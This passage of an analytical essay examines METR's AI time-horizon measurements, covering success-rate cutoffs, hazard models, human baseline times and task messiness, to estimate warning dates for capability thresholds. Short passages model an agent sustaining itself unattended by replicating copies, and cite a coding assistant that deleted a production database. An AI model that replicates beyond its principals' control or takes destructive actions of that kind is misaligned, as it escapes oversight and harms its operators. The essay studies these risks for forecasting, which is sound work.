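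The objection is most serious for Anthropic's threshold, because "double the rate" compares the sizes of two gains. Suppose an index rises 10 points in one year and 20 in the next. The rate of progress has doubled if every point represents the same improvement, but it hasn't changed if each of the later points represents half as much. Anthropic's definition partly avoids this problem through its example of effective compute, which has a meaningful unit, namely how much more computing power the old methods would have needed for the same result. But METR's figure of 1.9 comes from AECI, so using it to judge the threshold requires assuming that equal steps on the index represent equal progress.

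A task-horizon threshold only requires a measure that correctly ranks models as above or below it. If a developer sets the threshold at 20 hours, stretching or compressing the scale leaves the same models above that point. Whether 20 hours is the right threshold depends on what agents at that level can do, which the developer can investigate without knowing whether they are twice as capable as agents at 10 hours.

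Forecasting the date also requires a scale on which past progress has been regular, such as the logarithm of the horizon since 2019. That regularity is useful for prediction even if, as Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest, a doubling from three minutes to six is a much smaller improvement than one from three hours to six. METR's finding that Codex-Max was 2.9 doublings below its ceiling therefore gave a usable estimate of how long OpenAI had to prepare, but it was poor evidence of how much more capable a model would have to become to reach that ceiling.

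## What changes when the required success rate changes

METR's headline horizon is the length of task that an agent completes half the time. A developer might worry only once agents succeed 80% or 99% of the time, and agents reach those success rates later for tasks of any given length.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

In its 2025 study, METR found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, and between four and six times shorter for individual models. Both horizons grew at nearly the same rate, with doubling times of 213 days at 80% and 212 days at 50% in an early version of the study.

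If the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, requiring 80% success adds a fixed number of doublings before the warning date, just as a level error would. If the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, the difference is 2.3 doublings, or 16 months at a seven-month doubling time and a little over eight months at a 3.6-month doubling time. The 27-hour 50% horizon of November 2026 would then correspond to an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours. At the 3.6-month doubling time, the 80% horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours around May 2028, compared with September 2027 for the 50% horizon.

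The published ratios have widened. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 are METR's, as reported by Ord (2025) in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* and by tdo. The 80% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is derived from percentages in Alexander Barry's March 2026 note for METR.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
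| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10 |

On these numbers, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold in about a year, while the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold. Using the 50% doubling time to forecast the 80% horizon would therefore give dates that are too early.

Much of the widening probably comes from the curve fit, though. Occasional failures on trivial tasks lengthen Opus 4.6's 50% horizon and shorten its 80% horizon. When Barry counted every task under 15 minutes as passed, the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours, and the ratio between the two horizons fell to a little over four. Fitting one slope for all agents gave a ratio of about five. After he adjusted for errors in the human times, four different curves gave ratios between five and six. That range is a better guide than ten. The difference between a ratio of five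 and a ratio of ten is one doubling, or 3.6 months at the recent rate.

### A constant risk of failure

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, proposed a simple model that predicts the horizon at any success rate. An agent has the same small chance of failing in each minute of human time, however far into the task it has got. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, calls this chance the hazard rate. If the hazard rate is λ, the probability of finishing a task of length t is

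S(t) = e^(−λt)

Setting S(t) equal to a required success rate p gives a horizon of −ln p / λ. The ratio between the horizons at two success rates p and q is therefore

T_p / T_q = ln p / ln q

and λ drops out. For 80% and 50%, the ratio is 0.32. As a rough check, an agent that gets through one stretch of work with probability 80% gets through three in a row with probability 0.8³, or 51%.

This model is the chain of steps that Fogelson and colleagues used, with the steps made infinitely short. The 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The model also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons double together, since halving the failure rate λ doubles every horizon.

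The delays for stricter cutoffs follow from the same formula.

| Required success rate | Times shorter than the 50% horizon | Delay at 7-month doubling | Delay at 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 6.6 | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 69 | 3.6 years | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 693 | 5.5 years | 34 months |

Ord's evidence was mostly visual. He drew the exponential curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. The exponential curve did not fit the human baseliners. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half, so with a constant hazard rate it would have fallen below 1% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. People may be better at recovering from their own mistakes. Ord also noted another possible explanation: the data mix stronger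 and weaker people, and the long successes come mostly from the stronger ones.

### Other curves and the 99% horizon

METR's logistic curve has no fixed ratio. It gives

T₈₀ / T₅₀ = 4^(−1/β)

where β is the slope measured with natural logarithms. The average slope in METR's original suite, 0.6 per doubling of task length, is about 0.87 on this scale and makes the 80% horizon five times shorter than the 50% one. At 99%, the same curve gives a factor of about 200, where Ord's model gives 69.

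Ord withdrew his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026, after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), in which s sets the length scale. The hazard stays constant during a task if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k significantly below 1, and most were near 0.6. For people, k was about 0.37.

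With a k of 0.6, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. They succeed 35% of the time instead of 25% on tasks twice as long as the horizon, and 63% instead of 71% on tasks half as long.

Here is what the three curves imply for an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic, β = 0.87 | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
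|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 h | 5.4 h | 4.1 h |
| 90% | 4.1 h | 2.1 h | 1.2 h |
| 99% | 23 min | 8 min | 1.4 min |

The estimates differ by a factor of about two at 80% and by a factor of 17 at 99%. A factor of 17 is about four doublings, or nearly 15 months at the recent rate. Ord cites a case where the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's, a larger gap than in the table. The logistic fits METR's data slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

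Even with a logistic curve, the estimated 99% horizon depends on how the slope is fitted. For Opus 4.6, it is 19 seconds if the model has its own slope and about two minutes if all agents share one.

METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. A few broken tasks would also distort the results, because if one task in a hundred is impossible, even a perfect agent scores only 99%. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow the same trend as those at lower rates. That is a reasonable guess about the slope, but estimating a warning date also requires knowing how long the 99% horizon is now.

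### Whether the risk falls during a task

Ord took a k below 1 to mean that the further an agent gets into a task, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a horizon curve cannot support this interpretation, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

A mix of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard seem to fall even when it is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. Averaged over both kinds, the agent succeeds on 56% of two-hour tasks and 41% of four-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard would have predicted 31% at four hours (0.56 squared). The success rate is higher than predicted because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy half. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote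 to his first paper.

Zhao proves that a mixture of this kind could produce any logistic horizon curve with β of 1 or less. Tasks whose hazards rise could also produce the same curve. In Zhao's model, where each task's hazard is a common hazard multiplied by that task's difficulty, the curve shows only that k is at least β.

Repeated runs of the same task contain more information. In that model, the probability that r runs all succeed is

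m_r(t) = S(r^(1/k) × t)

If the hazard is constant, requiring success in two runs instead of one shifts the success curve by exactly one doubling of task length. The shift is larger if the hazard falls and smaller if it rises. If an agent always solved some tasks and never solved the others, both runs would succeed as often as a single run does, so the curve would not shift.

Zhao applied this to METR's public data and found no model whose 95% interval clearly indicated a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in TH1, the intervals indicated a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from separate batches in case runs launched together had failed for a shared reason. The TH1.1 results were weaker. Three of the five strong models that allowed the comparison between batches showed a rising hazard, and none of ten did when Zhao kept only the tasks that baseliners had timed.

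The positive result depends on several assumptions that cannot be tested with METR's data. Runs of a task must be independent once its difficulty is fixed, and the spread of difficulty must be the same at every task length. A one-hour task must also behave like the first hour of a longer one. Without that last assumption, a k above 1 may only mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time. Running agents on the same task cut to several lengths would help distinguish these explanations. Until someone does that, it is safer to rely on Zhao's negative finding that METR's curves give no evidence of an agent becoming more dependable the longer it works.

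### Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the difficulty of each task in TH1.1 and calculated 80% horizons in two ways. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty, and the "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has the same chance of completing a task picked at random.

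An agent's success rate on a task of average difficulty matches its average success rate across all tasks of that length at 50%, but not at 80%. An agent with an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty might have a 99% chance on an easier task of the same length and a 17% chance on a harder one. If tasks split evenly between those two kinds, it succeeds on only 58% of them. The average falls below 80% because an easier task can raise the chance of success by at most 20 percentage points, while a harder one can lower it by up to 80.

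For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was about 21 minutes and the marginal horizon was 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes. Moss put the marginal horizon for the best models at around six minutes, which he thought sounded short but was willing to believe. He argued that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, and that METR's figures were about ten times too long.

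Thomas Kwa and Barry replied in the comments that METR's method is already closer to the marginal definition, because it fits one curve to the results on every task, easy or hard. Moss accepted that he had been wrong to call METR's figures typical, but doubted that they were marginal either. Barry had built a similar model, and its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's. He suspected Moss's horizons were so short because Moss treated researchers' guesses about task length like measured times, so errors in the guesses looked like variation in difficulty.

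Barry's explanation is plausible and makes a tenfold overstatement unlikely, but the disagreement is still large. For one of the strongest models, Kwa put METR's 80% figure at 42 minutes. Moss's method gave about five minutes, and Barry's model would roughly double METR's figure, to 84 minutes. All three estimates use METR's data, yet the lowest and highest are about four doublings apart, which is more than a year of warning at the recent rate.

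Moss also fitted four growth curves and could not tell from the data which was right. One levelled off and almost never reached a one-month horizon. The other three gave these average dates for reaching it.

| Growth of the horizon | 50% | 80%, typical | 80%, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | February 2029 | October 2030 |
| Power law (free to speed up or slow down) | January 2028 | April 2028 | June 2029 |
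| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | February 2028 | January 2029 |

Kwa objected that TH1.1 leaves out the oldest models and that some of these curves would fit the full history badly. Moss refitted them to all of METR's data, and the scores stayed close. In the table, the success rate moves the date more than the growth curve does. The marginal cutoff shifts the date by 14 to 25 months, while the three curves differ by ten months at a 50% success rate.

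### Several successes in a row

Another way to demand reliability is to require success on every attempt. Zhao cites a 2026 preprint in which Merlet Echavarría used METR's repeated runs to find the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of passing four runs out of four. Averaged over models, this length was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon on TH1 and 2.39 times shorter on TH1.1. A 27-hour horizon would shrink to between 11 and 12 hours, a delay of about four and a half months at the recent rate of growth.

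This penalty is much smaller than it would be if runs were independent. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, an agent would need an 84% chance of success on each run to have even odds of passing four runs. On the average logistic curve, its 84% horizon is about seven times shorter than its 50% horizon. The real gap is smaller because repeated runs of a task tend to end the same way, as Nguyen and Fithian also found. Most unreliability on METR's tasks therefore comes from particular tasks that an agent cannot do.

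Agents look less consistent on other kinds of work. *New Paper*, a summary of a 2026 study of agent reliability, describes repeated tests on general-assistant and customer-service tasks. It reports that agents often failed on a second attempt at a task they had already completed, and that over 18 months, reliability improved only modestly while accuracy rose substantially.

### Choosing a cutoff for a gate

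The right cutoff for the success rate depends on how much a failure harms whoever is running the agent. For example, an attacker who wants to break into one particular system needs only one success, can see at once whether an attempt worked, and can try again if the failures go unnoticed.

Suppose the agent has a 27-hour horizon and the attacker runs it four times. If the runs were independent and all tasks of a given length equally hard, the agent would need only a 16% chance per run to have even odds of succeeding at least once. It would have that chance on tasks of about 185 hours, which is past the one-month mark. But runs tend to fail on the same tasks. Putting Merlet Echavarría's ratio into Zhao's formula gives a horizon of about 53 hours for four attempts, only double the original. Retries then bring the warning date forward by one doubling time, or 3.6 months.

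An attacker may do better than this by changing the instructions, the scaffold or the model between attempts. Switching targets may help even more. If an attacker would accept any of 20 similar companies as a target, and the agent has an independent 10% chance of breaking into each, it has an 88% chance of breaking into at least one. An agent's inability to do some tasks offers little protection when the attacker can choose others. For harms like this, even a 50% success rate may be too high a threshold, and a gate should test the agent with retries and a choice of targets.

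If an agent has to keep itself running unattended for 30 days and one failed day ends the attempt, it needs a 97.7% chance of success each day for even odds of lasting the month. If each day's work would take a person eight hours, that implies a 50% horizon of 240 hours with a constant hazard, about 610 hours on the average logistic curve and about 2,300 hours on the Weibull. A horizon that starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months would reach those lengths in 11, 16 and 23 months.

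The example treats the days as 30 separate tasks. If the month were a single 240-hour task, a 240-hour horizon would be enough on any of the curves. The example also assumes that the agent cannot recover from a failed day. Damage is sometimes permanent, as when a coding assistant deleted a production database, an example from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). But a replicating agent could make up for unreliability by making many copies of itself. If each copy has a 50% chance of setting up three working successors before it fails, the population grows by half in each generation, on average. Investigators could still stop the copies by finding a weakness common to all of them, so METR was right that replication takes some reliability, but the 30-day calculation probably overstates how much.

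AI research falls between these cases because staff can check the work. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing a task by hand, and people redo whatever the agent gets wrong, a 50% success rate makes staff 1.7 times as productive on those tasks, an 80% rate 3.3 times and a 99% rate about nine times. Staff can also raise the success rate by giving the agent shorter pieces of work that it nearly always completes. A single success-rate cutoff describes this poorly, which is another reason to measure the speed of research directly.

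Some people would rather set the cutoff at human reliability. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's baseliners. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. But the measure is extremely fragile, because the human and AI curves can run almost parallel and a small change moves their crossing point a long way. In a related discussion, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the measure's author concedes that Opus 4.5's figure drops to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks. The author adds that the forecast date for matching people moves only from early to late 2026. Even so, a gate could not use a horizon measurement that depends so heavily on the choice of baseliners.

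For unattended operation, a developer could instead run the agent for weeks in a contained environment and count how often it fails beyond recovery. This is slower than reading a 99% horizon off a fitted curve, but it tests the reliability that unattended operation requires. The developer can use the 50% horizon to decide when to begin. Under the constant-hazard estimate for the 30-day example, the trials should be ready by about October 2027.

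## How human completion times shift the estimate

A horizon at any success rate is measured in hours of human work. METR gets those hours by timing people or, for most of the longest tasks, by estimating. Errors shared by all tasks shift only the level of the trend, but errors that vary with task length also change its slope.

### How METR times people

METR reports that its baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average and that most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. For HCAST, the collection that supplied most of the longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues report that baseliners worked in the same software environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for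 finishing faster than other baseliners.

HCAST's human baseliners were not allowed to use some AI tools, but RE-Bench's could use language models, as *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out. That help probably made AI look slightly weaker, because it would have raised the human scores that agents have to match on RE-Bench.

Humans made about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks. Kwa and colleagues removed those that failed, were at tasks outside their suite, or had problems such as the use of banned AI tools. That left 286, or about three for each of the 97 HCAST tasks in TH1.

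With so few times per task, the choice of average matters. Suppose three people finish a task in one, two and 16 hours. The ordinary average is 6.3 hours and the geometric mean is 3.2. If the slowest person had taken 32 hours, the ordinary average would rise to 11.7 hours, but the geometric mean would rise only to four. The geometric mean also suits the success curve, which uses the logarithm of human time. Taking the geometric mean of the times is equivalent to averaging their logarithms.

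METR leaves out failed attempts because the length of a failure doesn't show how long success would have taken. Someone may give up after ten minutes or quickly submit a wrong answer. But a long failure can suggest a minimum for how long that person would have needed. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours and a third gives up after six. METR's rule takes the geometric mean of the two successful times, which is 2.4 hours. If the third person would have needed at least six hours, the geometric mean for all three is at least 3.3 hours, or 35% longer.

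An agent's failures shorten its horizon, but METR bases a task's length only on the times of people who finish it. Most of METR's human baseliners did not finish tasks of around 12 hours.

### Estimates on the longest tasks

When too few people succeed at a task, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked. These substitutes made up 12% of the completion times in TH1. For TH1.1, Nguyen and Fithian put the share at 29%, or about 66 of the 228 tasks.

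Long tasks are more likely than short ones to have estimated rather than measured human completion times. METR had measured times for six of TH1's 14 tasks of eight hours or more, but for only five of TH1.1's 31. The other 26 account for about 40% of TH1.1's estimated times. Only about one in five of its shorter tasks has an estimated time.

Horizon estimates for the strongest models therefore rely most on the least reliable completion times. A horizon of a few minutes depends mainly on tasks that people have been timed doing, while a 12-hour horizon depends on tasks whose lengths METR mostly had to estimate. Cotra gives this as one reason the latest models' horizon estimates were much noisier in 2026 than a year earlier.

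METR changed the human completion times of 26 existing tasks when it moved to TH1.1. For half of them, it did so because it had also changed the task.

TH2 depends even more on estimates. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of TH2's human times are estimates, a limitation that METR acknowledges. The 27-hour horizon of November 2026 therefore describes tasks that experts think would take a person about 27 hours, and few of those tasks may have been timed.

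Better estimates of human completion times on long tasks would require a lot of labor. METR's baseliners spent 2,529 hours on the entire original suite. Four attempts at each of four one-month tasks would take about 2,700 hours, and if people failed as often as they did on HCAST and RE-Bench, half of those attempts would produce no usable time. METR would also have to find skilled people willing to work for a month without AI, and developers in its productivity trial were already avoiding much shorter tasks that had to be done without it.

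Nobody knows whether experts' estimates of completion times are too high or too low. If experts underestimate how much time long projects take, as people often do, the true horizons of recent models are longer than METR's figures and growth has been faster. If they allow too much time for things to go wrong, the true horizons are shorter and growth has been slower.

Inaccurate human completion times can still produce a smooth trend. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a language model's estimates of how long the WeirdML tasks take humans, and a single curve fitted the results well from June 2023 to February 2026. If every estimate were three times too long, the curve would be equally smooth. A smooth curve only requires estimates that put the tasks in roughly the right order, with roughly the right ratios between their times.

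### Newcomers and maintainers

Even when measured perfectly, a task's completion time depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. An issue that would take a maintainer 15 minutes and a contractor two hours was about as hard for an agent as an ordinary two-hour task.

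This result supports METR's choice of baseliners, since an agent also starts without knowing the project, and newcomers' times predict what it can do. But a company that wants to know how much of its researchers' work an agent could take over needs the maintainers' times.

The warning date would move by eight to 15 months only if the contractors' ratio also held for long tasks, which depends on why newcomers are slow. In the example, the contractor spends an extra hour and three quarters. If that time goes to learning the code and would be the same for a job of any size, a month-long job would take the contractor only 1% longer than the maintainer, and the warning date would come a day or two later. A large research project surely takes longer to learn than that. If a newcomer needs an extra month, which is roughly how long Kwa and colleagues expect new employees to need before they are useful,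 a month-long job takes the contractor twice as long as the maintainer, and the date moves by 3.6 months.

| How long a newcomer needs to learn the project | Contractor time for one month of staff work | Delay at 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1¾ hours, whatever the job | 169 hours | 1–2 days |
| One month | 334 hours | 3.6 months |
| 4 to 17 times the length of the job | 835–3,006 hours | 8–15 months |

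The 8-to-15-month delay is therefore best read as a high estimate. The experiment covered only a few issues in code the maintainers knew very well, and the ratio varied more than threefold from issue to issue.

A fixed learning time would also change the slope. If the overhead were 1 hour 45 minutes, an agent whose horizon doubled from 2 hours to 4 in contractor time would go from 15 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes in maintainer time, a ninefold increase. The two growth rates would converge as horizons got longer and the overhead mattered less. So agents may have become useful to experienced staff more suddenly than METR's chart suggests.

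### The 70-day doubling time on SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis with SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human annotators had checked. Horizons again grew exponentially, but the doubling time was only about 70 days. If horizons grew from 27 hours to a working month at that rate, there would be six months of warning instead of 9.5.

Kwa and colleagues attribute the faster growth to the human completion times. Annotators had estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who already knew the code, and sorted the problems into broad time bands, without timing any engineers. Kwa and colleagues think these estimates were too low for all the problems, or at least for the easy ones, where the error was proportionally larger.

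If annotators underestimate how long easy problems take people but get hard ones right, AI progress looks faster than it is. Suppose an easy problem really takes 15 minutes and a hard one takes four hours, which is four doublings longer. If annotators label the easy one as five minutes, the labels are 5.6 doublings apart. Models that progress from the easy problem to the hard one then seem to have gained 5.6 doublings instead of four in the same number of months, so the estimated doubling time is 29% too short.

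On METR's own tasks, Kwa and colleagues' exploratory estimate of the doubling time for 2024 was about three months, and the later TH1 estimate for the period since 2024 was 109 days. To turn either of these into 70 days, annotators would have had to underestimate the 15-minute problems by a factor of roughly two to five relative to the four-hour ones. An error of that size is plausible because the annotators were imagining an engineer who knew the code, and not knowing it slowed METR's contractors by at least a factor of five. Learning the code also adds proportionally more time to a short fix than to a long one.

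The 70-day figure is weak evidence that horizons were growing faster than METR thought, and better evidence that estimated completion times can change a slope substantially. This is a concern for TH2, whose 3.6-month doubling time could be too short or too long if experts' estimates err differently for five-hour tasks than for 50-hour tasks.

A critic of METR's chart, replying to readers of Transformer, rejected the argument that similar trends on other benchmarks confirm the chart, partly because annotators had guessed the human completion times for many of those benchmarks. If such guesses tend to err in the same direction, agreement among several benchmarks is weaker evidence than it appears.

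### The reanalysis of November 2026

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on November 29, 2026, accounted for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and tasks that nobody had succeeded at. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference in speed between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. For example, the 27-hour horizon would be about 12 hours if METR's baseliners were that much slower than the professionals a developer has in mind, and 62 hours if they were that much faster. The 20-hour ceiling that METR used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lies between these two figures.

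An error this large would require METR's baseliners as a group to be unusually fast or slow. Recruiting from top universities and paying bonuses for speed would make them faster, while unfamiliar tasks would slow them down.

Taking people's failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks turned out to be longer than the successful attempts alone suggested. This should affect long tasks more, since people fail them more often. But even if the correction had grown from 28% for the first model on METR's chart to 47% for o3, it would have added only 0.2 doublings to the nearly 12 that separate them, shortening the doubling time by less than 2%.

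The next table converts the errors into changes in the warning date for a threshold that refers to real work.

| Source of error | Correction to the horizon | Change in date, 3.6-month doubling | Change in date, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseliners unusually fast or slow | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 | 4.3 months earlier or later | 8.4 months earlier or later |
| Failed attempts left out | Up by 28–47% | 1.3–2 months earlier | 2.5–3.9 months earlier |
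| Contractors lack context (same ratio for all tasks) | Down by a factor of 5–18 | 8–15 months later | 16–29 months later |
| Random errors in human times (Claude Opus 4.6) | Down by 36% | 2.3 months later | 4.6 months later |

The last row uses Alexander Barry's adjustment from his note for METR. Random errors in human completion times put some easy tasks among the long ones and some hard tasks among the short ones. An agent then passes more of the "long" tasks and fails more of the "short" ones than it would if the times were accurate, which flattens its success curve. For a model in the middle of the suite's range, the flatter curve can still cross 50% at about the same task length. A model near the top has few failures, so its flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, which lengthens its estimated horizon.

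Random errors can therefore make recent growth look too fast, even though they don't bias the times in either direction. The effect on a long trend is small, since Barry's correction removes about 0.65 doublings and Opus 4.6 was nearly eight doublings above the first version of GPT-4 on TH1.1. Over the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the same correction would remove almost a fifth of the growth, if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon needed no correction. This error is most likely to mislead forecasters who rely on the last few models to detect an acceleration.

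### Stronger baseliners on harder tasks

The doubling time could change if stronger baseliners attempted the harder tasks, which is the one bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. There are reasons to expect some bias of this kind. METR says that the contractors who attempted its software tasks had more experience than those who attempted machine-learning or cybersecurity tasks, so the strength of baseliners does vary across the suite. METR's rule of counting only successes would have a similar effect even if it had assigned people at random, because the time for a hard task comes from the minority who could do it, while nearly everyone finishes an easy one.

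Suppose METR's baseliners match typical professionals on one-minute tasks but are twice as fast on tasks they finish in ten hours, with the advantage growing steadily in between and beyond. The ten-hour tasks would take a typical professional 20 hours. The range from the one-minute tasks to the ten-hour tasks would then span 10.2 doublings instead of 9.2, and the true doubling time would be about 10% shorter than measured, or 3.2 months instead of 3.6. The 27-hour horizon would be about 60 hours for a typical professional.

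The warning time for a one-month horizon would fall from 9.5 months to less than five. Most of that loss comes from the longer present horizon. The steeper slope accounts for only about half a month because the threshold is close. The change in slope would matter more for a threshold of several years of work.

Ignoring this bias would also lead a developer to prepare too late. The bias would partly offset the effect of the contractors' lack of context, but nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger for tasks that take weeks.

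ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test whether some tasks' completion times are too short because only the fastest baseliners finished them. An analyst who knew which attempts came from the same person could compare baseliners on the tasks they had in common, estimate each one's speed, and correct those times. METR could replace names with random labels to protect the baseliners' privacy. The data would help with TH1 and TH1.1, but it could not correct the many completion times in TH2 that are not based on any human attempt.

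## Messy work and tasks without automatic scoring

METR measures its time horizons on unusually tidy tasks. In the original suite, a program scores every task, no task involves another person or agent, and very few tasks penalize a single mistake. The environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that most AI benchmarks use similarly self-contained tasks that are easy to check.

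Agents may handle messy work worse than people do. If they improve at it as fast as they improve at tidy tasks, a trend measured on tidy tasks would overstate their time horizon on messy work but not how fast it grows. If they improve more slowly, the trend would overstate both.

### Sixteen messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 properties that make real work harder than test tasks and that they expected to matter for AI. Two contractors and a researcher marked which of these applied to each HCAST and RE-Bench task, and the number that applied is the task's messiness score.

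| Factor | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Irreversible mistakes | A fairly weak worker in the field would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their score in the first half of the task |
| Dynamic environment | Things that matter for success change even if the agent does nothing |
| No means of checking | The agent cannot check its answer or score partway through without substantial work |
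| Unstated requirements | A solution could meet every stated condition and still be useless, and the scoring takes this into account |

A request for a good small language model is an example of the last factor. A model could reach the required accuracy but take a minute to produce each word.

The average task in the suite scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. That would make such research, which matters a great deal for automating AI R&D, messier than any task in the suite.

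Among tasks of equal length, each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points. For an agent that succeeds about half the time, an extra point has the same effect as making the task about 45% longer, which amounts to a delay of two months at the recent growth rate. A research paper is roughly six to 12 points messier than the average task. If the effect stayed the same at those scores, horizons on such work would be about nine to 80 times shorter, and the warning date would be 11 to 23 months later.

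That is a long way to extrapolate. The effect of messiness may also be overestimated within the suite, because Kwa and colleagues chose factors they thought made tasks hard for the models of the time. Messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation in success that task length did not explain.

Agents' failed runs suggest why messiness matters. Without unit tests or an answer-checking script, agents often could not tell whether they had solved a problem. In two of the hardest tasks relative to their length, the agent had to work out a hidden function while using probes sparingly. Agents also tended to guess how software worked and read its documentation only after an error.

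But a messier task is not always harder for AI. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues gave meaningless names to the files and folders in a task about finding a fact in a folder of documents. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, while o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it because the document used a slightly different name, and guessed. The new instructions left out the name, so o1 searched more widely.

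### Progress on the messier half

Kwa and colleagues also split the tasks into a messier half and a cleaner half. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. The researchers found no sign of slower progress or a plateau on the messier tasks.

This is good evidence that a moderate amount of messiness changes the level of the trend but not its slope. It is weak evidence about research papers, because even the messier half contains no task with more than eight of the 16 messiness factors.

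No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR should have made this its main result, because those tasks are closest to real software work. The success rate is low partly because messier tasks in the suite also tend to take longer. But Witkin is right that METR's headline horizon, taken alone, made agents look more useful for ordinary software work than they were.

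Witkin also rejects the argument that flaws in the tasks affect only the level of the measured horizons and not the slope of the trend. About a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. He matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's suite and found that 21 consisted of tasks that were public or had public solutions. Memorized answers would raise scores on some tasks and not on others, which could distort the slope. Alexander Barry later found that removing the public tasks changed most models' horizons by only 5% to 10%, which partly addresses this concern. His check did not cover private tasks with public solutions.

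One reader of Witkin's article replied that critics should write down exactly how far they expect the trend to carry over, so that later evidence can show whether they were right. Much more evidence was available by late 2026.

### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests can check whether code produces the right output, but they can't easily check whether a project's maintainers would accept it. In 2025, METR compared automatic scoring with human review on 18 tasks from open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the solutions METR reviewed was ready to use as is. Common problems included missing tests and poor documentation. In 2026, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench.

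Suppose an agent passes the tests on 80% of tasks of a certain length. If maintainers reject half of those solutions, only 40% of its attempts are acceptable. On METR's average success curve, making the tasks eight times longer would cause the same drop. At the recent rate, time horizons take about 11 months to grow eightfold, or three doublings.

If maintainers kept rejecting half of the passing solutions, the gap would widen as agents improved. For an agent that passes 95% of the tests, the same rejection rate would have the same effect as making tasks 33 times longer. Even an agent that passed every test would produce acceptable work only half the time. The slope of the real-world trend therefore depends on whether the rejection rate falls as models improve.

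Rejection also makes the remaining work look larger than it is. A human contributor normally gets a reviewer's comments and a chance to fix the problems, and adding documentation takes much less time than rewriting the code.

Human scoring is expensive because the reviewers need to know the project. Kwa and colleagues had people score solutions to issues from METR's own code on a scale from zero (needs a fundamental rewrite) to one (ready to merge). Maintainers' scores correlated at 88% to 91% with each other, while contractors' scores correlated at only 50% to 60%. Maintainers were also faster, averaging 3.5 minutes per solution compared with eight for contractors.

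### Evaluation design, philosophy and freelance projects

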